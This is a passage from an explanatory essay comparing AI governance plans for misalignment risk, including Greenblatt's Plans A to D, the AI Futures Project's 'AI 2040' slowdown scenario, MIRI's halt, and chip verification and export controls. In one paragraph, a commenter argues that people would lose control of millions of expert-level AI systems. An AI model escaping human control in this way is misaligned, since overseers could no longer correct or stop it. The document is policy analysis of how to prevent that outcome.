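Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, and the AI Futures Project both sort plans by how much political will they need. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) estimates how much time each plan would provide for safety work, and Marsh describes who would act.

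| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down and check on each other | 10 years |
| B | The US government builds a lead, spends it on safety and sabotages uncooperative projects | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company that is somewhat concerned about alignment spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Companies race, and a few concerned employees do what they can | Almost none |

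The 16-month pause that came out best in one of Bostrom's examples would fit within Plan B but not Plan C. Marsh thinks Plans C and D are the most likely and Plan A the least likely.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The plan is much less restrictive than MIRI's halt. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Plan A therefore keeps far more of AI's economic benefit than a halt would, but most people would still lose the bargaining power that their work gives them.

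In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi collects objections to the plan and does not endorse it. He says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should reject the plan. He discusses a critic's view that China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that preserved an American lead. He fears that, if so, no terms would suit both countries.

The plan's supporters accept that the deal might not last. In a comment on Zvi's post, someone who appears to speak for the team that modelled the plan puts the chance that it would collapse or become much weaker before 2040 at about 50%. The scenario's agreement begins in 2029, so if the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year. At that rate, an agreement would have a 73% chance of lasting five years but only a 15% chance of lasting 30.

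This is the AI Futures Project's main reason for not choosing a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S. It believes an agreement is more likely to survive if AI keeps improving and people receive some of the gains. MIRI, which wants the world to be ready for a halt of several decades, has to assume a much lower yearly chance of collapse. That might be realistic if a frightening accident had persuaded most governments that superintelligence would kill everyone, since a government that believed this would not want to restart.

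Plan A also offers better protection than a shutdown against a country that cheats, but worse protection against the AI itself. Under Plan A, legal AI keeps improving, so a secret project would have to catch up with rivals that are still advancing. The same commenter estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of building AI that matches top human experts before 2040 without being detected. Under a shutdown, a secret project would only need to overtake models that had stopped improving. But Plan A allows millions of AI systems to reach the level of top human experts, and another commenter argues that people would lose control of so many, however strictly governments regulated them.

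If the world follows Plan C or D for several years, switching to Plan A will become harder. Marsh points out that there will be more chips to find, more of them will come from China's own factories, and the two governments will be negotiating with more at stake and worse information. Marsh therefore recommends starting with a modest agreement that limits neither country, in which both share information about their progress and verify each other's large data centres.

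Marsh also wants a register of chips, along with equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models. Installing and checking this equipment would take a few thousand vetted workers. If unplugging the chips were the only reliable check, AI companies would lose their main source of income and would lobby hard against any deal.

Supporters of a later agreement disagree about whether the United States should first extend its lead. The Institute for Progress recommends tighter export controls, to give the country more time and a stronger position in negotiations. The AI Futures Project is divided. Export controls could prevent an agreement or make one possible, depending on how much each country expects to gain from a race. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to each country and a race is worth 4 to each, so both prefer the agreement. If export controls shifted two points of the race's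 value from China to the United States, the race would be worth 6 to the United States, and it would refuse to sign. But if the race were initially worth 2 to the United States and 6 to China, China would refuse, and the same controls would make the race worth 4 to each, so both would prefer the agreement.

Whether a longer lead makes an agreement more or less likely depends on which country is less willing to sign. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination and Trump rejected "globalist" regulation. If those statements reflect what the two governments would accept, a longer American lead would make an agreement less likely.
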